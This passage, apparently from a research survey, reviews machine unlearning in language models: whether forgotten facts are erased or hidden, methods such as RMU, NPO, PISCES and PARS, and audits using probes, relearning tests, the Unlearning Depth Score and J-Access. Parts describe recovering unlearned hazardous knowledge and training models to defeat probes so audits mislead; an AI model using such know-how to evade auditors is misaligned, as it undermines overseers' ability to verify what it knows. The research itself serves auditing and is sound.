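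Knowing the right region made no significant difference. This held for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all four methods, and both measures of how well unlearning balanced forgetting against keeping other knowledge. Lee and colleagues also tested three published techniques for locating knowledge. Unlearning in the regions these techniques selected worked slightly worse than unlearning in random ones. They conclude that the weights a developer must change for effective unlearning "are not strictly determined".

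When unlearning took place outside the region that had learned the facts, the weights in that region did not change, yet the model still scored about as well on forgetting. Those scores were based on the model's output, so they couldn't show whether the facts had been erased or overridden. Examining the model's internals may not settle the question either. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the MLP outputs to match those of a reference model, and changing the wrong region achieved a comparable match. A model can therefore look much like one that never learned the facts while the weights that learned them are unchanged.

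Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ran a related experiment and added a relearning test. They trained personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, into randomly chosen weights of two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary text could still update all the weights during this training. They then used AUROC to measure whether unlearning had changed the chosen weights more than the others. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, barely better than chance. A comparison method given the locations of the details scored 0.915.

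They then trained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people and counted how many of the forgotten email addresses came back. The fewest came back with the method that was given the location of the knowledge. This suggests that location matters more for whether knowledge can return than for what a model outputs straight after unlearning, which would reconcile the result with Lee and colleagues' findings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the best existing method resisted relearning equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. The method that was given the location also had a different training objective from the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

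The method used to locate a fact may also affect how well editing removes it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes between tracing which components affect the output, as causal tracing does, and identifying the MLPs that look up facts about the subject. If a developer blocks only the later step that extracts the answer, the fact still enters the activations and might come out by another route. In tests on sports facts and a broader public set of facts, unlearning aimed at the lookup step held up better against changes in question format and against relearning, and it had fewer side effects.

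Knowledge is easier to remove from some models than from others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning methods, with the same data, to different models. All three methods did less collateral damage in models where the target knowledge was more separate from other knowledge. Hazardous facts about an organism probably share a lot with ordinary biology, which would make them hard to remove without damaging other knowledge.

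Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues each confined the facts in their experiments to chosen weights. Both teams acknowledge that a model may spread a fact more widely under ordinary training, which can change every weight.

### Erasing a concept through its features

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik, et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for precise erasure. Its method, PISCES, uses SAE features to remove only the part of each MLP vector that belongs to the target concept. A single vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting all of it can damage unrelated knowledge.

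It begins by converting the direction of each SAE feature into words and selecting features whose top tokens match the concept, which the researchers then check by hand. Next, it runs the model's MLP vectors through the SAE. This is reasonable because the SAE was trained on MLP outputs, which are sums of these vectors. If $m_f^i$ is the activation of feature $f$ on vector $i$, and $\hat{m}_f$ is the highest activation of that feature on any vector, PISCES edits the vectors for which

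$$m_f^i \ge \tau\, \hat{m}_f,$$

where $\tau$ controls how many vectors it changes. In each of these, it sets the feature to a negative value, $-\mu\hat{m}_f$, with $\mu$ controlling the strength of the edit. It then rebuilds the vector and writes it back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and baseball, with 50 questions about each. The table compares PISCES with MEMIT, RMU and another fine-tuning method, ELM. All figures are percentages of the model's accuracy before erasure. The last column shows accuracy on the erased concept after the researchers retrained the model on texts about it, excluding any that contained the answers.

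| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

Immediately after erasure, PISCES was only slightly ahead, and its lead over RMU in Llama (7.7% against 8.3%) was well within the margin of error. The differences were much clearer after retraining. Llama recovered at least 93% of its original accuracy with each of the other three methods, compared with 65% with PISCES. In Gemma, MEMIT limited recovery about as well as PISCES, but it also removed most of the model's knowledge of similar subjects.

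PISCES improves on methods that barely erase anything, but it falls well short of removing the knowledge. Retraining raised accuracy on the erased concepts from 14% to 52% of its original level in Gemma, and from 8% to 65% in Llama. The retraining texts didn't contain the answers, so much of the knowledge probably survived the edit.

The method also depends on the SAE. In Gemma, the better the selected features matched a concept, the less the model could answer about it after the edit (a correlation of −0.72 across the eleven concepts). PISCES did best on concepts with precise features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It did worse on uranium, because the SAE had no precise features for it. Selecting more features didn't make up for poor ones, since erasing concepts with many selected features tended to do more damage to the model's general knowledge.

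Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they can erase only concepts that the SAE has captured. The rare entities that SAEs are most likely to miss would therefore also be the hardest to erase this way. Even when a concept has good features, an auditor who checked only those features after the edit could be misled. PISCES suppresses those same features, but the model may still be able to recover more than half of its accuracy.

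## After unlearning, is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

Residual knowledge is knowledge that stays in a model after unlearning. Much of the knowledge that PISCES was meant to remove seemed to stay. An auditor would like to detect residual knowledge from the activations, without any retraining. How well this works depends partly on the unlearning method.

### How unlearning methods work

The most direct approach runs ordinary training in reverse. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Since this can easily damage the whole model, gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

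$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

Minimising the total pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Other methods train the model to prefer different answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can reward it for choosing a substitute, such as "I don't know", over the original answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only makes the original answer less likely, without using a substitute. Deeb and Roger also tested a cruder method that trains the model on wrong answers stated as facts.

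RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes activations instead of answers. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activation on text $x$ at a chosen layer of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the original weights. In the form given by *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), RMU minimises

$$\left\| h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{retain}}) \right\|^2,$$

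where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ is a fixed length. The first term pulls the activations on all forget-set text towards a single meaningless point. The second keeps the activations on other text where they were. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the method for hazardous knowledge, and cited the failure of linear probes to recover that knowledge as evidence that the unlearning was robust.

### What removal would mean

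Deeb and Roger distinguish removing information from making it harder to access. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949, and a developer who trains a model there and then makes it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the true answer, the condition is

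$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, no method of examining the unlearned weights could help anyone guess the year. The definition covers only facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge.

A model can fail this standard without ever answering "1948". For instance, gradient ascent trains the model against the correct year. If this makes the probability of 1948 suspiciously low, anyone who notices can work out the answer.

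Calculating this quantity for a real model would take many training runs in worlds with different facts, so in practice researchers have to estimate it indirectly. The definition is still useful for seeing what a probe can establish. For a given text, the model computes an activation $R$ from its weights, and a probe computes an output $h(R)$ from the activation. Neither step can add information about the answer, so

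$$I(h(R); Y) \;\le\; I(R; Y) \;\le\; I(U(\theta); Y),$$

provided that the probe has not learned the answer from another source. A probe that reliably reads the right answer therefore shows that the weights still carry it. A probe that fails puts no upper limit on what the activations contain, let alone the weights.

### Testing for removal by retraining

Deeb and Roger's own test retrains an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether separate ones return. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and split each set of facts into five groups of 157, retraining on four groups and testing on the fifth. They chose facts that give little away about one another, so a model that had really lost the fifth group should not get it back. The result is a recovery rate:

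$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Three of the sets tested knowledge from pretraining, the model's main training on general text: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and a filtered version of the WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to keep by at most 5%. Gradient difference and RMU greatly reduced accuracy on what the model was supposed to forget, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

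Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so even complete removal would not bring the recovery rate to zero. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is more than four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

On the set of years, retraining brought back most of the unlearned facts even after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies consistently find that a little retraining can restore much of what a model has unlearned.

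The fourth set consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model in a short extra training run. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, close to the best score of a model that had never seen the birthdays (31.2%). Facts learned recently, in a separate run, may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is, and the TOFU benchmark uses facts of this kind, about invented authors.

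They also checked whether the test detects knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. This left the weights trained on the birthdays intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. After retraining on some of them, accuracy on the others rose to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep.

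This is encouraging evidence that the test rarely misses hidden facts, but it covers only one way of hiding them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining might fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because recovering one fact would not recover the others. A model that passes the test might therefore still have the knowledge.

### When retraining teaches the test

A relearning test can also overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning, if the retraining itself supplies that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen on TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though it had never seen those facts. The questions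 presumably share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the author.

An auditor can correct for this by retraining a reference model on the same facts and counting only the difference between the two models. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, but no comparable model exists that never learned about the 20th century, so their argument about the pretraining facts depends on how independent those facts are. Shared patterns may explain some of the recovery of 88% or more, but probably not all of it.

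Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data, such as when both were multiple-choice questions. An auditor who doesn't know which format the developer used for unlearning could therefore underestimate what remains. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, most of the knowledge returned even though unlearning used plain text and retraining used multiple-choice questions.

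### Hidden from the output but not from the activations

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it changes the model under test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) looks for residual knowledge in the activations instead. It begins with a theorem about how a model's last step could hide a fact.

In that step, a matrix $W$ turns the final activation $R$ into token scores, which then become probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Now suppose that moving the activation along some direction $v$ raises every token's score almost equally. The direction is then nearly invisible in the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues call it $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

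$$\min_\lambda \max_i \left| (Wv)_i - \lambda \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that each score changes by the same amount $\lambda$, give or take $\varepsilon$.

Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, and let $\mu_S$ be the average position of the activation along $v$ for each value of $S$. Around that average there is random variation, which the theorem assumes to follow a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$ and to be independent of the fact and the question. Then

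$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $Z$ is the next token, $C$ is the text so far, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. On the left is the information about the fact in the activation, which is at least a certain amount. On the right is the information in the output, which is at most a certain amount. The left bound doesn't involve $W$ at all. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the fact, while the activation can hold as much information about it as one likes.

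The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, not that unlearning produces it. As written, the left bound is useful only for facts that vary continuously. For a choice between 1948 and 1949, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the bound becomes trivial. Even then, two answers are easy to tell apart if they put the activation in clearly different places along $v$.

### Probes that write answers

To test whether real unlearned models still contain hidden facts, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer its own copy of the model's output matrix and trained the copy to produce answers from that layer's activations. They trained these probes on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the rest. They used three benchmarks, each with a different model: TOFU, MUSE-News (news articles and questions), and the biology questions from WMDP.

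One news question was about the year in which a television presenter had hosted a stag party, and the correct answer was 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but in each of them a probe at layer 28, a few layers before the end, produced "2005". In these models the later layers seem to hide the answer, whereas in the theorem the output matrix alone does. Across the news questions, probes on the final layers of every unlearned model recovered more than the model's own answers revealed.

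Test results conflicted most for RMU. It appeared to remove more knowledge than NPO or a simplified version of NPO, since accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice biology questions was 31.2% after RMU, 42.5% after NPO and 41.6% after the simplified version. Linear probes also found little in the RMU model. But probes that generated written answers recovered substantially more from it than from the other two models.

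The linear probes in the original RMU work had to choose among four options at a single token position. Unlearning can defeat such a probe by scrambling the order of a few candidate tokens at that position. A probe that writes a whole answer has many more chances to detect remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger had already pointed out that RMU models with low probe scores can still be jailbroken, and here a stronger probe found leakage in the activations as well. When a probe fails, an auditor has to consider that it may have been too weak.

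A different risk with stronger probes is that they may learn answers from their own training questions instead of reading them from the model. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a trainable copy of the output matrix has about 131 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe with a yes-or-no output. TOFU has many questions about each author, so a probe this large may infer some held-out answers from the questions it was trained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results for the same probes on a model that never learned the facts. Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a model would score above zero on TOFU, so it isn't clear how much of the leakage measured there is real. The party year is harder to explain this way, since the other news questions contain little information about it, but it is a single example.

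### Training a model against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It adds the probes to the unlearning objective:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is small when the model no longer gives the forgotten answers, $P$ is a set of layers, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the best probes on those layers for the current weights. The minus sign means the model's score improves when even the best probes fail.

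The table shows how much of the correct answers to the forgotten news questions appeared in the models' responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. SAM is a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Model | After unlearning | After relearning | Best of 64 sampled answers, before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | – | 96.4 |
| NPO | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 |
| SAM | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 |
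| PARS | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 |

PARS did best after relearning, which is good evidence that suppressing information in the activations does more than change the answers. (Its score after relearning was about 10% better than SAM's, although the paper's text gives 19%.) But the improvement is modest. After relearning, the model still scored 71% as high as the original, and a user who sampled 64 answers would often have found the right one. On TOFU, PARS and NPO scored the same after relearning. These scores also cover the whole forget set, including the part that the researchers retrained the model on, so some of the recovery comes from teaching it the information again.

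PARS makes later audits harder to interpret. Once a developer has trained a model to defeat probes on certain layers, the failure of similar probes on those layers is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In Dingeto's experiment, for example, the model learned to defeat the readout but kept its ability to answer. An auditor would need a test that the developer had not trained against.

### Measuring what the old and new models share

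Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Let $B$ be the activation on a text before unlearning and $U$ the activation on the same text afterwards. Their target $Y$ is whether the text belongs to the forget set. They divide the information about $Y$ as follows:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{before only}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{after only}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

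Information found only in the old model counts as unlearned, and information found in both models counts as residual. To estimate the residual information, Goel and colleagues train a linear probe on each model's final layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes can predict $Y$ under that restriction, the more information the models share.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality is the benchmark's usual score for how closely a model's output matches a reference model's.

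| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The reference model serves as a control, and its residual score is almost zero, as expected. SimNPO and RMU have nearly the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves almost twice as much residual information. Residual scores followed the same order in a Gemma and a Qwen model.

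RMU did best in Goel and colleagues' study, but it leaked heavily under Reisizadeh and colleagues' text-writing probes, and Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge by retraining. The studies used different models and facts, but the choice of probe is a likely reason for the different results. Goel and colleagues relied on simple linear probes, which RMU already seemed able to defeat. TOFU may also make unlearning look more effective than it is, since its facts come from a short extra training run, although Deeb and Roger found that RMU's recovery rate stayed high even on facts of that kind.

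The target $Y$, membership in the forget set, is also a poor stand-in for knowledge. A model could lose every fact about an author and still represent the name as special, perhaps because it had learned to abstain whenever the name came up. It could also stop representing the name as special but keep some of the facts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured membership and leave more specific attributes to later work.

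The residual score does, however, predict how often fine-tuning can undo the unlearning. Across models and methods, the correlation was 0.60–0.71, compared with 0.39–0.51 for an existing test of whether a text was in the training data. A high score is therefore a good reason to reject a claim of successful unlearning. A low score is very weak evidence of success, because the method estimates only a lower bound on the shared information and the true amount could be much larger. Goel and colleagues nonetheless suggest that a score near zero might serve as a certificate of success.

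### Suppressing SAE features

None of these tests uses SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) shows that suppressing a feature does not necessarily remove the associated knowledge. Suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French intact. An auditor who looked only at the feature, or only at the model's writing, would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer knew French.

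*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, November 2026) tested feature suppression with unusually careful controls. It used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In each of three layers, Seo and Kim picked the 64 features that were most active on cybersecurity text compared with general text. They then trained the model to reduce its activations along those features' directions. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random directions per layer and with 64 randomly chosen SAE features. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

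| What the training suppressed | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected features had the largest effect, lowering accuracy from 43% almost to guessing, but suppressing random directions produced about two-thirds of that drop. Without this control, the result would have looked like precise removal. Suppressing the selected features also did the most damage to general knowledge. When Seo and Kim asked the models to write their answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, the model with the selected features suppressed gave 91 empty responses, and the one with random directions suppressed gave 90. Much of the apparent forgetting was probably a general failure to answer.

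A further comparison used much weaker suppression and repeated the training three times. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell to 41.2% with selected features and 41.1% with random directions, so selecting features no longer gave an advantage.

Part of the explanation is that an SAE sets negative values to zero, so a feature can be inactive on ordinary text even when that text has a large negative component along the feature's direction. In two of the three stages of writing that Seo and Kim examined, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text, but general text had larger components along the same directions. Suppressing those directions therefore affects general text too. An auditor also can't conclude from an inactive feature that the activation has no component along that direction.

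The choice of features was also unstable. Repeating the selection on a different sample of texts from the same stage of writing kept roughly 42–45 of the 64 features in a layer. Only about 16–27 were the same between early and late stages, so an auditor who checked the features selected at one of these stages would miss most of those selected at the other. However, matching the suppressed features to the stage of writing brought no clear benefit.

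### Reviving a concept through its features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used SAE features to test whether an erased concept could return. They studied image generators edited to stop drawing certain things, such as cats or a painter's style. They used an SAE trained on the original generator to find features that responded less to the concept after the edit. They then built a direction from the original generator's values on about 30 of these features and added it to the edited generator's activations, without changing its weights or the prompt. As a control, they put the same values on randomly chosen features.

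They tested 67 combinations of concept and erasure method in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector found it in at least 20 percentage points more images than with the random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. They recovered the concept in 40 combinations: 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

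The total of 40 is generous because it takes the better of two ways of choosing layers, which separately recovered 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test results. On new scenes, with the method fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for the random features and 21 of 48 for the original generator. The gain of about 15 percentage points over the random features fell short of their own threshold. Human raters judged that 10 of 20 sampled cat images showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene, against 1 of 20 for the random features. In a small test on a newer generator, the gap was smaller, at 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

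Even a clear recovery is ambiguous, because the added direction carries information from the original generator. When Shi and colleagues applied an earlier version of the cat direction to prompts for dogs, the generator produced pictures of cats. The edited generator must still be able to turn the direction into a picture of a cat, so some of its ability to draw cats probably survived, though Shi and colleagues leave open how much. The problem would be worse for facts in a language model, because a direction taken from the original model's activations might contain the answer "1948". An auditor who added that direction would be giving the unlearned model the fact it was supposed to have forgotten.

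The failures are also hard to interpret. Directions built from a few SAE features rarely restored the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but a direction built without an SAE, from the average difference between whole activations, restored their brushwork. An auditor who relied on features alone would have wrongly concluded that the edited generators could no longer produce that brushwork.

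## Can an internal audit certify that one fact or entity is gone?

An auditor worried about one dangerous fact needs a result for that fact, but most unlearning evaluations report an average over a whole forget set. Two audits from 2026, the Unlearning Depth Score and J-Access, measure what knowledge remains inside a model after unlearning. Both score each fact as well as the whole model, so they are natural candidates for certifying that a single fact is gone.

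### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests whether the original model could still recover a fact from the unlearned model's activations. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) uses three models: the original, which learned the forget set; a reference model, which trained on everything else; and the unlearned model. All three process the same question followed by its correct answer, such as an invented author's birthplace.

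The researchers first take the reference model's activations at one layer, at the positions where a model predicts the answer, and insert them into the original model. The original model usually becomes less confident in the answer because the reference model never learned the fact. For layer $l$, $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ is the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. The researchers repeat this for every layer and keep only the layers where the drop is above 0.05, treating smaller drops as noise.

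They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning removed the fact at that layer, the two drops should be about the same. If the fact is intact, the original model can still read it from the inserted activations, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ should be close to zero. The score for one fact is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},$$

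where "clip" replaces negative ratios with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. Layers that hold more of the fact count for more. Here is an example with invented numbers for a model with three layers:

| Layer | Drop with reference activations | Drop with unlearned activations | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | ignored (below 0.05) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

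The score is $(0.50 \times 0.20 + 1.50 \times 0.40)/(0.50 + 1.50) = 0.35$. A score of 0 means the fact is intact and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model, so this fact is about a third of the way to being erased. A model's score is the average over its facts.

Using the original model to interpret activations can reveal knowledge that converting them directly into words misses. In one model trained to say "I don't know", direct conversion suggested that unlearning had mostly erased an author's genre, "historical fiction", with a score of 0.80. The UDS, on the same scale, was only 0.21. Unlearning seems to have shifted the activations into a form that the original model's later layers could still use but the fixed vocabulary matrix could not decode correctly.

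To check that the score detects knowledge, Lee, Kim and Jo compared 30 models that had trained on the forget set with 30 that had not. The score separated them with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. The next best measure, at 0.947, compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers and did not require access to activations. A UDS of 0.77 separated the two groups best, and they suggest it as the threshold for judging that a model's knowledge has been erased.

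They also applied the score to 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods. Nobody knows how much of the targeted knowledge each model still holds, so 0.971 doesn't describe the score's accuracy on them. The researchers tested its stability instead. They took the models that still worked well and that UDS classed as erased, then compressed them or retrained them briefly on the forget set. On scales where 1 is perfect stability, UDS scored 0.968 for compression and 0.900 for retraining.

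A model can have a high UDS and still show other signs of the material it was meant to forget. The best version of UNDIAL, a method that teaches a model to lower the probability of the original answers, had a UDS of 0.871, well above the threshold. But it scored 0.091 on tests that try to tell from a model's output whether it trained on certain texts, where a score of 1 would match the reference model.

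### The missing reference model

An auditor of a commercial model could rarely calculate UDS in full, because building a reference model for facts learned in pretraining would require repeating the pretraining without those facts.

Lee, Kim and Jo tried leaving out the reference model and averaging $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ over all layers and facts. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as UDS did, with a rank correlation of 0.994, where 1 means the orders are identical. But the result no longer has a fixed scale, so an auditor could tell which of several unlearned models had changed most deeply, but not whether any of them had changed enough.

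*Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. It recommends that when retraining a model without the data isn't feasible, researchers use the strongest reasonable substitute as the reference and state what it is. It adds that unlearning should not suppress an ability the reference model has. A model that never trained on a set of hazardous texts might still work out some of their content from ordinary biology. Matching that model would count as perfect unlearning, but it wouldn't show that the unlearned model is safe.

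There is also a theoretical obstacle to certifying unlearning from a model's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from the way training works: each step changes the weights according to an average over a batch of examples,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_t, x_i),$$

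where $b$ is the number of examples $x_i$ in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore replace every batch that contains the forbidden text with one that doesn't, reach practically the same weights on paper, and claim that the existing model has already "unlearned" the text. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only offer auditable evidence of having followed a particular procedure.

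This argument matters more for privacy than for hazards. Someone who wants their data removed may care whether the developer used it, even if the resulting model would have been the same. An auditor of dangerous knowledge cares about what the model can do, and two identical models are equally dangerous whatever their training data. The argument doesn't rule out a test for knowledge, but it means a model's resemblance to one that never saw the text doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it.

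### J-Access and the Jacobian lens

J-Access, the audit in *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), checks whether a forgotten entity comes up inside the model when a prompt implies it without naming it. For instance, a prompt might describe an invented author's birthplace and best-known novel. If the author's name is among the words that rank highly in the model's middle layers, the association has survived, even if the model never writes the name.

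Reading words from a middle layer requires some care. Multiplying an activation by the vocabulary matrix, as the model does in its last step, assumes that middle and final layers represent things in the same way. Unlearning can make that assumption less reliable. Song and colleagues therefore use the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_T$ is the activation at a later layer, the lens calculates

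$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change in each entry of $h_\ell$ would change each entry of $h_T$, at the same position or a later one, averaged over ordinary texts. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by this matrix maps it to the later layer. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and multiplying by the vocabulary matrix $W$ then produces a score for every token. Because the lens replaces the remaining layers with a single average matrix, it can miss anything those layers do only in particular contexts.

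A prompt counts as showing access if a token from the entity's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. Song and colleagues leave out prompts to which the unlearned model responds with the name, since ordinary questioning would catch those. They then place the share of prompts showing access, $A$, on a scale between the reference model and the original:

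$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Suppose the name comes up on 60% of the prompts in the original model, 20% in the reference model and 48% in the unlearned one. J-Access is then $(48-20)/(60-20) = 0.7$. Unlike with UDS, a higher score means that more remains. J-Access also depends on a reference model, so it has the same practical drawback as UDS.

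Song and colleagues applied the audit to 398 publicly released models, produced by applying eight unlearning methods to TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. In 85% of them, access was higher than in the reference model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median J-Access was 0.69, so the typical model's access had fallen less than a third of the way from the original model's level to the reference model's.

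The results varied greatly by method, with a median of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for one of the methods that train a model to answer "I don't know". RMU, which had left the least residual information in the study by Goel and colleagues, had a median of 0.88. Models made with the same method also differed widely, so an auditor can't judge a model by its unlearning method.

Several checks suggest that J-Access measures something real. The signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen, and it remained stable when the researchers recalculated the lens for the unlearned models. Models with higher J-Access also tended to have a lower UDS (rank correlation −0.72), even though J-Access comes from decoding words and UDS from patching activations.

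### A forecast for the model, not for the fact

A trace inside a model matters more if it shows that the knowledge could return. Song and colleagues therefore ran a relearning test on some of the unlearned models. They retrained each model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others, with the reference model as a control.

They counted a fact as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the correct wording rose from below half of the original model's overlap to at least half. "Excess revival" is the share of revived facts minus the share in the reference model. They also recorded how many training steps each model needed before its average probability for the correct answers reached half the original level.

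| What J-Access had to predict | Result | Value if it had no predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps a model needed to recover | −0.70 (rank correlation) | 0 |
| A model's excess revival | +0.35 (rank correlation) | 0 |
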